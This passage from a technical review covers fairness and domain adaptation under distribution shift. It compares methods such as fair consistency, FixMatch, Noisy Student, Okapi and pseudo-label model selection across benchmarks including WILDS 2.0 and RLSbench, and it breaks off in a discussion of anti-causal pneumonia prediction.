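The main test used two collections of face photographs from different sources, with UTKFace as the original population and FairFace as the new one. Classifiers predicted gender, with race as the sensitive attribute, after training on about 8,600 labelled photographs from UTKFace and 24,600 unlabelled ones from FairFace. CFair is another adversarial fairness method, with a separate adversary for each class. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy in per cent and the equalised-odds gap in percentage points. The variances are useful mainly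 for comparing methods.

| Method | Accuracy, UTKFace | Gap, UTKFace | Accuracy, FairFace | Gap, FairFace | Variance, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.9 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| Laftr | 93.2 | 2.4 | 74.4 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Laftr + DANN | 91.3 | 2.7 | 74.3 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| CFair + DANN | 90.9 | 4.4 | 74.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Laftr + FixMatch | 96.6 | 2.2 | 83.9 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| CFair + FixMatch | 96.1 | 2.8 | 83.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
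| Laftr + fair consistency | 96.1 | 2.6 | 85.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| CFair + fair consistency | 95.7 | 3.9 | 84.5 | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Laftr halved the gap on UTKFace, but on FairFace its gap was almost the same as ERM's. Adding FixMatch to Laftr raised accuracy by over nine points but did little to reduce the gap. Balancing the groups then cut the gap by 39% with Laftr and 31% with CFair, and slightly raised accuracy. CFair with DANN had an equally small gap, but its accuracy was about ten points lower.

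An and colleagues also removed parts of the Laftr version one at a time.

| Version | Accuracy, FairFace | Gap | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| No consistency loss on FairFace | 82.4 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| No consistency loss on UTKFace | 82.5 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Equal weight for every group | 84.3 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Teacher fixed at the start | 79.1 | 6.7 | 3.5 |

Most of the benefit came from the consistency loss itself rather than the deployment sample. Applying the loss to UTKFace alone raised accuracy from Laftr's 74.4% to 82.4%, and adding FairFace images contributed another three points. Including these images left the equalised-odds gap practically unchanged but reduced the variance by more than half.

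A second experiment used fewer labelled photographs (5,000) and more unlabelled ones (about 53,000). Fair consistency again had the highest accuracy and by far the lowest variance. But its equalised-odds gap was 7.0 points with Laftr and 7.3 with CFair, compared with 6.1 for plain ERM and 5.3 for CFair with FixMatch. An and colleagues describe these results as consistent with the first experiment, which is true of the variance but not of the gap.

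The variance and the equalised-odds gap can disagree because the variance also counts differences between men and women, while the gap compares races within each gender. Suppose accuracy is 95% and 91% for men of two races and 75% and 71% for women. The gap is 4 points. If training changes these to 85% and 79% for men and 87% and 81% for women, the variance falls by 90% but the gap rises to 6 points. Some of the fall in variance may therefore come from more equal accuracy between the two genders the model predicts, which does not make the model fairer by race.

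The tests also used some deployment labels to select models. For every method with access to the deployment sample, An and colleagues chose the version of the model with the highest accuracy minus equalised-odds gap on a labelled validation set from the deployment population. They chose the ERM and Laftr models using training-population data. This difference favours FixMatch and fair consistency over the methods without a deployment sample, but it does not affect the comparison between those two methods.

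### Transformations that change the label or the group

An and colleagues identify the choice of transformations as the method's main limitation. With only cropping and flipping, correct labels spread less far, and accuracy on FairFace was 77.3%, eight points lower than with the full set of transformations. The result was no less fair, as the equalised-odds gap was 4.3 points, slightly smaller than with the full set.

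Transformations that are too strong cause a different problem. An and colleagues tried 14 transformations one at a time, averaging over three runs. Rotation alone gave an accuracy of 84.3% and a gap of 6.3 points. The largest gaps, from 8.2 to 8.8 points, came from changing the colour balance, changing the contrast, and solarising, which inverts bright pixels. The main experiments left these three out because they can change a person's apparent race, and so move a photograph out of its group. The evidence of harm, however, came from labelled deployment data. An and colleagues kept brightness changes, which gave a gap of 6.4 points, although these can also change how dark a person's skin looks.

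With tabular data it is harder to know which changes preserve the label. An and colleagues trained classifiers on Californian census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and tested them on the other states. They transformed the records by shifting age, education and working hours within a range and replacing some other entries, such as place of birth, at random. They left gender and occupation unchanged. This assumes, for example, that two people who differ only by five years of age have similar incomes. An and colleagues acknowledge that better transformations may exist. The model trained with Laftr was fair in California but became unfair in other states. Fair consistency reduced the unfairness in most of them and slightly improved accuracy.

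A transformation can also preserve the correct label in one group but not in another. Suppose adding five years to someone's age never changes the correct label in group A, but changes it for 10% of group B, which has more people at the start of their careers. A perfectly consistent classifier gives both versions of each person the same answer, so it must be wrong on one version for that 10%. If half of these errors are on the original records, the penalty lowers accuracy by five points in group B and not at all in group A. The theorem excludes such pairs because it requires neighbours to share a label, but the training loss includes them.

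For photographs, developers can check this by asking people to label transformed images from each group, but they cannot look up the income of a hypothetical person who is five years older.

### Confidence thresholds that leave a group out

Self-training can widen differences between groups even without a distribution shift. *The Rich Get Richer* (2021) explains that a group with low initial accuracy gets worse pseudo-labels, and consistency regularisation then trains the model to predict the same wrong class for different versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, An and colleagues found this pattern with 500 labelled images. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each class received. For example, if accuracy in a class rises from 60% to 84%, and would reach 90% with every image labelled, the share is 24/30 = 0.8. With FixMatch, the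 classes with high initial accuracy gained the most, and the weakest lost accuracy. Balancing the consistency loss raised the share considerably for the weak classes.

The threshold screens out uncertain pseudo-labels, but it can also exclude a group entirely. Suppose the teacher's confidence ranges from 0.90 to 0.99 in group A and from 0.80 to 0.94 in group B. With a threshold of 0.95, group B contributes no pseudo-labels. The weights used by An and colleagues cannot correct this because group B has no pseudo-label loss for them to multiply.

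*Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL* (Liang and Li, 2026) shows that a fairness penalty can make matters worse by lowering a model's confidence. The paper's penalty reduces the differences between groups' average predictions, as demographic parity requires. A model can satisfy it by giving everybody a probability near 0.5. No prediction then passes the confidence threshold, so the loss on unlabelled data is zero. Liang and Li prove that this loss remains zero for all sufficiently similar models, so the unlabelled data cannot move the model away from this solution.

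The collapse occurred on Adult, a US census dataset. With a penalty weight of 100, the share of pseudo-labels that passed the threshold fell to 2%. Macro-F1, which averages performance over all the labels, fell to 0.15, compared with 0.18 for FixMatch without a penalty. Both scores are low because the model had to predict 23 labels describing income, type of employer and occupation. On another census dataset, the model sometimes gave everyone the same confident answer. In that case most pseudo-labels pass the threshold, so a developer who monitors only the pass rate would miss the failure.

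Liang and Li's method adjusts two weights after every epoch, one on the fairness penalty and one on a term that rewards confident predictions. It monitors several signals, including the pass rate and performance on labelled validation data. The table shows the results for predicting income on the Adult dataset. A higher F1 score is better, and a lower demographic parity gap is fairer.

| Method | F1, income | Demographic parity gap, income |
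|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, no fairness penalty | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Fixed penalty weight of 10 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Adjusted weights | 0.69 | 0.15 |

The adjusted weights preserved the model's performance but gave up part of the gain in fairness.

These experiments were a deliberate stress test without a distribution shift, and they measured the pass rate over all groups together. They show that a fairness penalty can eliminate almost all pseudo-labels, and the same mechanism could eliminate one group's pseudo-labels first. The overall pass rate would barely reveal this, because losing every pseudo-label from a group that makes up 5% of the sample lowers it by at most five points. Developers should therefore record the pass rate for each group.

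### Fairness without a deployment sample

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, try to keep a classifier fair in deployment using only the training data. They start from a bound on the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' average predictions. The gap in deployment is at most the gap in training plus the size of the change in each group's average. If both groups have a positive rate of 40% in training, and the rates become 45% and 37% in deployment, the gap grows from 0 to 5 + 3 = 8 points.

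Without a deployment sample, nobody can measure these changes. Jiang and colleagues substitute changes to the model's own weights. For each group a, their regulariser is

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the average of f_{θ+ε}(x) − f_θ(x) over the training examples in group a,

where θ stands for the model's weights and ρ limits the size of the change ε. Training lowers this term for both groups along with the classification loss and the training gap. The result is a model whose average predictions move little when its weights change slightly.

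Jiang and colleagues justify this by proving that, under general conditions, some change in the weights has the same effect on the average loss as a given distribution shift. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that this change is small, and the developer has to choose ρ without knowing the shift. In their tests with artificial shifts on Adult, the method's demographic parity gap was 0.4 points under the mildest shift, compared with 0.8 for an adversarial method. Under the strongest shift, the gap was 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the adversarial method. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to an approximation that is accurate only for mild shifts.

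They also trained models to predict income in Michigan and tested them in California, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Penalty on the training gap | 75.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Adversarial method | 73.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
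| Fair consistency | 74.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Weight perturbation | 74.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Fair consistency was no fairer than ERM here and slightly less accurate. This is weak evidence against the method, because Jiang and colleagues describe their version only as balancing the consistency loss across groups, and don't mention transformations or a deployment sample. The method also targets equalised odds, so the true positive rates are a more appropriate comparison. But a simple penalty on the training gap did better on both fairness measures with almost no loss of accuracy, so tests of more complex methods should include it.

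Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, consider a narrower kind of shift, in which only the proportions of the groups change. Let r₀ and r₁ be the rates at which a model gives positive predictions in two groups, and let π be the share of the second group in the population. The overall positive rate is

r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

If a classifier's positive prediction rates are 80% in one group and 40% in another, its overall rate falls linearly from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population, π, goes from 0 to 1. The size of the slope is the demographic parity gap, so a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall rate does not depend on π.

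The developer chooses a target rate t and a range of possible values for the proportion π. Taturyan and colleagues train 30 logistic regressions on the same data, reweighted to represent populations with different values of π. They then find the weighted average of these models that has the lowest estimated loss while keeping the average squared distance between the overall positive rate and t at most δ. Reweighting works here because logistic regressions with few features, unlike large networks, cannot memorise every training example.

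The limit keeps both the slope and the distance from t small. Suppose δ is 0.0001 and the possible proportions are spread evenly from 10% to 90%. Ignoring sampling error, the guarantee keeps the overall rate within 1 percentage point of t when the groups are equal in size, and within 2.7 points when the proportion is 10% or 90%.

This guarantee covers a different problem from An and colleagues'. If only the proportions change, r₀ and r₁ stay the same, and so does the demographic parity gap. The method adds control over the total number of positive decisions, which matters to a lender that can approve only a fixed share of applicants. For a medical test, a stable positive rate may be undesirable if the disease is more common in one group, because the number of sick people then changes with π.

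Taturyan and colleagues trained on Californian census records and tested on 11 other states, with race as the sensitive attribute. Their model's positive rate was the closest to t in every state, and its accuracy was similar to or higher than that of the other methods. Two standard fairness methods gave too few positive predictions in states with a high proportion of white residents. On Adult, however, strictly enforcing demographic parity reduced the new method's accuracy more than its competitors'. The new method's positive rate also varied somewhat between states, because the guarantee does not cover differences between their populations other than racial composition.

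## Whether unlabelled deployment data beat plain training on real datasets

An and colleagues raised accuracy on a new collection of faces by 11 points with their fairness method, but they chose the datasets and transformations themselves. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test of seven existing methods on eight of the ten *WILDS* datasets. Their extension, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples and leaves the labelled training and test sets unchanged.

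### Eight datasets and seven methods

The unlabelled examples come from sources a developer could realistically use. Satellites photograph every country, for instance, and hospitals store many slides that no pathologist has marked. Where possible, the researchers trained on unlabelled data from the test population itself. They had no such data for iWildCam and CivilComments, so they used other cameras and other comments.

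| Dataset | Task | What changes | Unlabelled examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal species in photographs from automatic cameras | Camera | 819,120 from 3,215 other cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in lymph-node tissue | Hospital | 600,030 from the test hospital |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Year and region | 173,208 from the test years |
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area in satellite images | Country | 55,275 from the test countries |
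| GlobalWheat | Position of wheat heads in field photographs | Place, time and sensor | 8,997 from the test sessions |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity of molecules | Molecular scaffold | 517,048 with the test scaffolds |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Demographic groups mentioned | 1,551,515 other comments |
| Amazon | Star rating of product reviews | Reviewer | 268,761 from the test reviewers |

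CORAL and DANN match features. Pseudo-Label relies on pseudo-labels alone, and FixMatch adds consistency regularisation. Both update the pseudo-labels continually from the start of training. Noisy Student is similar but updates them much less often. It trains a teacher to convergence on the labelled data, uses it to pseudo-label the unlabelled images, and trains a student to convergence before making new pseudo-labels.

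The remaining two methods use the unlabelled data before the model learns the task. SwAV sorts images into clusters and trains a network to put two transformed versions of an image in the same cluster. Masked language modelling trains a network to fill in hidden words. Both networks are then trained on the labelled examples in the usual way.

Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method by random search, choosing the settings and stopping point on labelled data from a population in neither the training nor the test set. For Camelyon17, this was a separate hospital. On the image classification datasets and PovertyMap, they also gave ERM the same random image transformations as the other methods, which made it a much harder baseline to beat.

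### Gains on two datasets

The table gives scores on the test population, and higher is better in every row. Macro F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones. "All labels" means ERM trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples, which the researchers had for four datasets. A dash means they did not run that combination.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV or masked words | ERM, all labels |
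|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy % | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | – |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy % | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
| PovertyMap, correlation in the worse of urban and rural areas | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
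| GlobalWheat, accuracy % | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision % | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – | – |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy % | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Amazon, 10th-percentile accuracy % | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 | 56.4 |

Methods that used unlabelled data scored higher than ERM in five of the 35 comparisons. Noisy Student and SwAV each beat ERM on both Camelyon17 and FMoW, which accounts for four of the five. The fifth was a gain of 0.3 points on CivilComments, well within the variation between runs. CORAL and DANN did not beat ERM in any comparison.

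Without image transformations, ERM scored 70.8% on Camelyon17, 11 points lower than with them. Against that weaker baseline, CORAL would have appeared to gain seven points instead of losing four. The transformations include random colour changes, which resemble the differences in staining between hospitals. Much of ERM's improvement therefore came from prior knowledge of the shift. ERM's accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for Noisy Student.

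The last column shows how much the extra data would have helped with true labels. On FMoW, those labels would have added 23.9 points, and Noisy Student gained 3.0 points without them. On CivilComments and Amazon, even true labels would have added less than three points, so no method could have shown a large benefit on these two datasets.

Sagawa and colleagues first checked that their implementations worked. On DomainNet, a standard test in which a model trains on photographs and then classifies sketches, every method except CORAL beat ERM. They offer several reasons for the worse results on *WILDS*:

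- FixMatch starts using pseudo-labels before the model is accurate and changes them all the time, which may explain why it lost to ERM on datasets where Noisy Student won.
- Good transformations exist for photographs but not for text or molecules. Cropping a picture of a wheat field can remove the wheat heads that the model has to find.
- The iWildCam methods had no images from the test cameras, and the cameras that supplied the unlabelled images differ from the labelled ones.
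- BERT, the language model behind the text classifiers, had already trained on text similar to comments and reviews, so further training on such text added little.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately. For example, FixMatch and Noisy Student differ in more than how fast they update. In An and colleagues' experiment, updating the teacher after every pass worked better than keeping it fixed, so slower updates are not always better. A lack of transformations also cannot explain the results on PovertyMap, because the methods did use transformations there. Sagawa and colleagues note that SwAV did worse than plain training on PovertyMap even though its training on unlabelled images doesn't depend on whether the final task is classification or regression.

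### Matching neighbours across domains

In a direct reply, *Okapi* (Bartlett, Romiti and colleagues, 2022) argues that the unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0 can improve on ERM with the right method. It proposes a form of consistency regularisation that needs no image transformations. The method compares an image with similar images from other domains, such as other cameras, while FixMatch compares two versions of the same image.

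An encoder turns each image into a feature vector, scaled to length 1. For each image, labelled or unlabelled, Okapi finds the k images from other domains with the closest features. The regulariser is the average squared distance to these neighbours. Each squared distance equals 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a neighbour with c = 0.9 has a squared distance of 0.2. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus λ times the regulariser.

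The nearest image from another camera may still be a bad match, such as when no other camera has photographed the same species. To remove such pairs, Bartlett and colleagues use two callipers, a tool from studies that compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. A small classifier uses an image's features to estimate the probability that the image came from each domain. The first calliper, called the fixed calliper, drops images whose probability for any one domain is too high. With a limit of 0.95, an image with a probability of 0.99 of coming from one camera gets no match and adds nothing to the regulariser. The second calliper rejects pairs whose estimated probabilities differ too much.

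Finding neighbours among all the images would require new features for the entire dataset after every training step. Okapi instead searches a memory bank that holds only the most recent feature vectors. If the encoder changed quickly, the stored vectors would soon be out of date, so a second, slower encoder produces them. Its weights θ′ follow the main encoder's weights θ by the rule

θ′ ← ζθ′ + (1 − ζ)θ,

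with ζ close to 1.

Because the penalty applies to features rather than predicted classes, the method works for both classification and regression, and for both images and text. It assumes that neighbours from different domains usually have the same correct output. If the encoder places a deer at night next to a boar at night, the penalty will pull the two species together. The callipers would not prevent this mistake, because they depend only on which domain an image came from. Bartlett and colleagues show matched photographs of the same species in different lighting, but these are selected examples.

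### Does Okapi change the conclusion?

Bartlett and colleagues tested three of the eight datasets. They also reran ERM and FixMatch, using ConvNeXt, a newer image network, for the two image datasets. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over three runs for iWildCam and five for the others.

| Dataset and measure | ERM, 2021 | FixMatch, 2021 | ERM, new run | FixMatch, new run | Okapi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
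| iWildCam, macro F1 | 32.2 | 31.0 | 33.3 ± 0.3 | 35.2 ± 0.7 | 36.1 ± 0.9 |
| PovertyMap, correlation | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.55 ± 0.10 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy % | 66.6 | – | 68.5 ± 2.2 | – | 69.7 ± 2.0 |

The iWildCam result is a counterexample to the earlier finding. Okapi beat ERM by 2.8 points, about five times the standard error of the difference. But FixMatch also beat ERM there once it had the newer network, and Okapi's lead over FixMatch is less than one point. The change of network therefore explains much of the reversal of Sagawa and colleagues' result for this dataset.

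On CivilComments, the gain of 1.2 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3. Bartlett and colleagues call the gain significant and say that Okapi matches a model trained with all the labels. But that model comes from the 2021 experiments, and ERM alone scored 1.9 points higher in the new run than in the old one. The gain on PovertyMap is also small compared with the spread across runs. Each PovertyMap run used a different split of the countries, so some of the spread comes from the countries rather than the method, and comparing methods within each split would be more informative. Removing the callipers lowered the correlation only from 0.55 to 0.54, although the mean squared error rose from 0.33 to 0.36.

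*Okapi* shows that unlabelled data can help on iWildCam, but it does not overturn the broader finding that gains on WILDS are uncommon and depend on the dataset. It reports no results on the wheat, molecule or Amazon review datasets, where no method in WILDS 2.0 beat ERM.

### When class proportions change as well

Most benchmarks for these methods keep the classes in roughly the same proportions in training and deployment. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied the proportions. They started with 56 pairs of training and deployment populations from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments. Within each pair, examples of the same class already differed between training and deployment. The team then resampled the deployment data to change how common each class was, which gave 560 pairs, and trained more than 30,000 models.

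The new class proportions are random draws from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. The draws average out to the original proportions, and a smaller value of the parameter α spreads them more widely. With two equally common classes, one class's share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points when α is 10 and 41 points when α is 0.5.

When class proportions changed little between training and deployment, the adaptation methods often beat a model trained only on the labelled training data. When the proportions changed more (α = 0.5), all the methods except Noisy Student did worse than that model on the image datasets. Zhao and colleagues' theory predicts this for DANN, but Garg and colleagues also found it in methods that do not match features, such as FixMatch. Three methods designed for changing proportions often did worse than the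 training-only model too.

Two corrections helped almost every method. The first roughly balanced the classes in both datasets. Before each pass through the data, the researchers sampled equally from each class in the training data and in the deployment images, using the model's current predictions to assign the deployment images to classes. The second adjusted the resulting model's predictions, because it had been trained as if every class were equally common. The researchers multiplied each class's predicted probability by its estimated share in deployment, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

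For example, suppose the balanced model gives a patient a 60% chance of being sick, and 10% of patients in deployment are sick. The corrected probability is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14%.

The share of each class in the deployment data can be estimated without labels if the model's error rates stay the same in deployment. If a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 24% of the deployment sample, the share s of sick patients satisfies 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.24, so s is 20%. When the appearance of the classes changes too, the error rates may change, which would make the estimate inaccurate. Garg and colleagues still used estimators of this type, to test how well they worked in practice.

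When class proportions changed a lot, the two corrections together often added 2 to 10 percentage points, but when proportions stayed the same, they made less than half a point of difference. Reweighting slightly hurt a few methods, including Noisy Student, when the change was small. After correction, many methods beat models trained only on the labelled data, even at α = 0.5, but no method was best everywhere. FixMatch did best on images, and a version of DANN whose discriminator also sees the predicted classes did best on tables. On text, the best choice was to train only on the labelled data and use the deployment sample just to estimate how common each class was and reweight the predictions.

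FixMatch did well in *RLSbench* but never beat ERM in WILDS 2.0. These results don't necessarily conflict, because *RLSbench* uses different tuning rules and averages over many pairs built from standard photograph collections, where FixMatch has usually done well. That average is weak evidence of how FixMatch will do at a new hospital.

### Choosing settings without deployment labels

Every regulariser has a weight λ, and most have further settings, including when to stop training. Developers cannot set λ by minimising the training loss, because λ = 0 always gives the lowest value. Held-out training data are little better. On Camelyon17, Pseudo-Label scored 91.3% on new slides from the training hospitals and ERM scored 90.6%, so a developer comparing those scores would have chosen Pseudo-Label, which scored 14 points lower than ERM at the new hospital. A low value of the regulariser does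 not guarantee accurate predictions either, since Zhao and colleagues' example had perfectly matched features and a wrong prediction for every deployment input.

Some researchers use deployment labels to choose the settings, which makes the reported gains too large. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and their measured scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 will then score about 3.7 points above its true score, a difference larger than most of the gains reported above. Adaptation methods have more settings than ERM, so choosing settings this way can inflate their scores more.

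The stopping point alone can make a large difference to accuracy. Garg and colleagues compared stopping training when accuracy was highest on held-out training data with stopping when it was highest on deployment data, and found a gap of about 2 points on images and 8 points on tables. Sagawa and colleagues' rule, which uses labels from a third population, is fairer than using deployment labels, but it only helps if that population differs from the training population in a similar way to the real deployment population. A developer working with hospital data needs labels from more than one hospital to follow this rule, because one hospital has to be kept out of training.

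Under covariate shift, another way to select a model is to apply importance weights to the held-out training examples. The weights still have an effect when a network memorises its training set, because it wasn't trained on the held-out examples. But errors in the estimated density ratio can still lead to a poor choice.

### Choosing λ with pseudo-labels

Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, avoid density ratios. They study kernel models, which predict from weighted similarities between a new input and the training inputs. In their setting, λ multiplies an ordinary penalty on the size of the function. The developer uses the deployment sample u₁, …, uₘ only to choose which trained model to keep.

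1. Split the labelled training data into two halves.
2. Train one candidate model for each value of λ on the first half.
3. Train a separate model, called the imputer, on the second half with a very small penalty.
4. Use the imputer to predict a probability for each deployment input.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss on the deployment inputs, using these probabilities as labels.

The developer must not round the imputer's probabilities to 0 or 1. Rounding 0.7 to 1, for example, makes the selection favour overconfident candidates.

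The small penalty on the imputer is the least obvious part. It is easiest to understand with squared error. Let f* be the true function, f a candidate and f̃ the imputer. For each deployment input,

(f − f̃)² = (f − f*)² − 2(f − f*)(f̃ − f*) + (f̃ − f*)².

The developer can average the left side over the sample, but wants to rank candidates by (f − f*)². The term (f̃ − f*)² is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking. In the product term, the imputer's random errors tend to cancel over many inputs, but its systematic errors do not. A large penalty causes systematic errors by making the imputer too smooth, while a small one causes mostly random errors. In a simulation with 16,000 labelled examples, raising the imputer's penalty from 0.00001 to 0.001 increased the selected model's excess risk (its deployment loss minus that of f*) from 0.011 to 0.114.

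Weill and Wang's main theorem expresses the difficulty of the shift as an effective sample size, n_eff. Let Σ and Σ₀ be the matrices of average products of the kernel's features in training and deployment. Then n_eff is the largest t, up to the number of labelled examples n, for which

tΣ₀ ≤ nΣ + cI,

where c depends on the noise and the loss. The inequality means that, in every direction, n training examples vary at least as much as t deployment examples would, apart from the constant c. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the excess risk of the selected model is at most

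n_eff^(−2s/(2s+1)) + 1/m,

where s ≥ 1 measures how smooth the kernel's functions are. The main term is the rate the developer would get with n_eff labelled examples from deployment, even though the method is told neither n_eff nor the density ratio.

Suppose n is 10,000 and no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in training. Then n_eff is at least 1,000, and with s = 1 the main term is at most 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as large as without a shift. If the shift is mild, about 460 deployment inputs are enough to make the 1/m term unimportant. If a stronger shift lowers n_eff to 100, about 22 are enough, because the main term is much larger. These figures ignore constants.

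Wang had already proved such a result for squared error, where the solution has an explicit formula. The new proof covers logistic regression and models for counts, whose solutions have no such formula. It assumes pure covariate shift and that the kernel can represent the true function. It does not cover neural networks, or the weight on a regulariser such as DANN's or FixMatch's.

The method also did well in a small test that satisfied the covariate-shift assumption. Weill and Wang split measurements of 900 raisins of two varieties so that one feature had different distributions in training and deployment. The best λ for deployment was about 100 times the best λ for training. Averaged over 100 random splits, choosing λ on held-out training data gave a deployment log-loss of 0.502. Two versions of density-ratio weighting gave 0.469 and 0.478, pseudo-labels gave 0.428, and the true deployment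 labels gave 0.373.

They then tried the idea outside the theory, using pseudo-labels to decide when to stop training on Camelyon17 with DINOv2, a large image network already trained on unlabelled photographs. In three runs, selecting with held-out patches from the training hospitals gave epochs 8, 18 and 21, with an average log-loss of 2.09 at the new hospital. Selecting with pseudo-labels gave epochs 1, 2 and 13 and reduced the average to 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the best choice. Two of the three models selected with pseudo-labels still had a higher log-loss than 0.69, the score of a model that gives every patch a 50% chance of containing tumour. Because log-loss penalises confident errors heavily, these models may still have classified most patches correctly, but their probabilities would have been unsafe to use.

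### Reruns with large pretrained models

The image networks in WILDS 2.0 were small by current standards, and Okapi's results show how much a newer network can change the ranking. Larger networks, pretrained on far more data, might already be insensitive to many of the differences that adaptation methods try to remove. But large-scale pretraining does not guarantee this. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that *WILDS* remained hard for CLIP without training on its tasks.

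Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a rerun in *Who Needs Labels?*, which compared methods on iWildCam, FMoW, protein microscopy images and chest X-rays. Every method started from the same version of DINOv3, a pretrained network with 306 million parameters, and the adaptation methods could also use unlabelled images from the test set. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled data, the adaptation methods did substantially better on FMoW, worse on iWildCam and about the same on the other two datasets, apart from CORAL on the microscopy images.

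As in 2021, the methods beat ERM on some datasets and lost to it on others. They did better on FMoW than before, when only Noisy Student and SwAV beat ERM. The iWildCam result weakens one of Sagawa and colleagues' explanations, because the methods now had images from the test cameras and still lost. They may have lost partly because class proportions change between cameras, which photograph different mixes of species, but Gardès and colleagues did not test this.

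Fine-tuning did not always help. On iWildCam, it did worse than leaving DINOv3 unchanged and training only a small classifier on its features. An adaptation method that beats fine-tuning could therefore still do worse than leaving the network unchanged.

The best method in these tests, Gardès and colleagues' FINO, used no deployment images. It scored 52.9 on iWildCam and 53.3 on FMoW. FINO continues DINOv3's self-supervised training on images from the training population and adds information recorded with each image. On FMoW, it trains the features to encode the region but not the year, and on iWildCam it trains them not to encode the time of day. It removes information by reversing the gradient, as DANN does. Developers have to decide which information to keep and which to remove, so they still need some idea of what will change, but they can get it without collecting a deployment sample.

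Research on driving raises similar doubts. The usual task is to label every pixel of a street scene after training on labelled computer-generated images and unlabelled real ones. *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (2025) notes that adaptation with large pretrained networks performs nearly as well as training on labelled real images, and asks how much of that performance fine-tuning on the computer-generated images alone could achieve. These networks may also need different regularisers. Englert and Dubbelman report in *VFM-UDA++* (2025) that a common penalty on feature distances had harmed performance with such networks in earlier work. After they adapted the penalty, changed the network to use features at several scales and added data, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose by 1.4 points on a standard test.

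Choosing settings is still a problem with better networks. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) compares training on a few labelled images with methods that also use unlabelled ones, though it does not focus on distribution shift. In one test with CLIP, FixMatch scored 62.2% and training on labelled images alone scored 61.6% when the true labels guided the choice of settings. When the settings were instead chosen with RankMe, which needs no labels and selects networks whose features vary in many independent directions, FixMatch scored 51.2%, 7.1 points below the 58.3% from labelled images alone.

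## Fairness and robustness across hospitals

An and colleagues used one penalty term to make a classifier fair and another to make it consistent on new data. In some medical tasks a single penalty can do both, because a model with equal error rates in two groups keeps its accuracy when the link between group and disease changes. Whether this works depends on what causes what in the data and on what else differs between the hospitals.

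### When equal error rates keep the risk stable

In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) study the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays, with sex as the protected attribute. They assume that pneumonia and sex both affect the image, so the task is "anti-causal", meaning that the model predicts a cause from its effect. They also assume that neither pneumonia nor sex causes the other, though the two may be correlated in a hospital's records, perhaps because of which patients doctors refer there.

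The theory covers shifts that change this correlation and nothing else. The share of women among pneumonia patients may change, and so may the share among healthy patients. The overall rate of pneumonia stays the same, women with pneumonia look the same on X-rays everywhere, and so do the other three combinations of sex and disease. Let R(v, y) be the model's average loss on patients of sex v with label y. The risk in any such population is

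Σ_y P(y) · [P(woman | y) · R(woman, y) + P(man | y) · R(man, y)].

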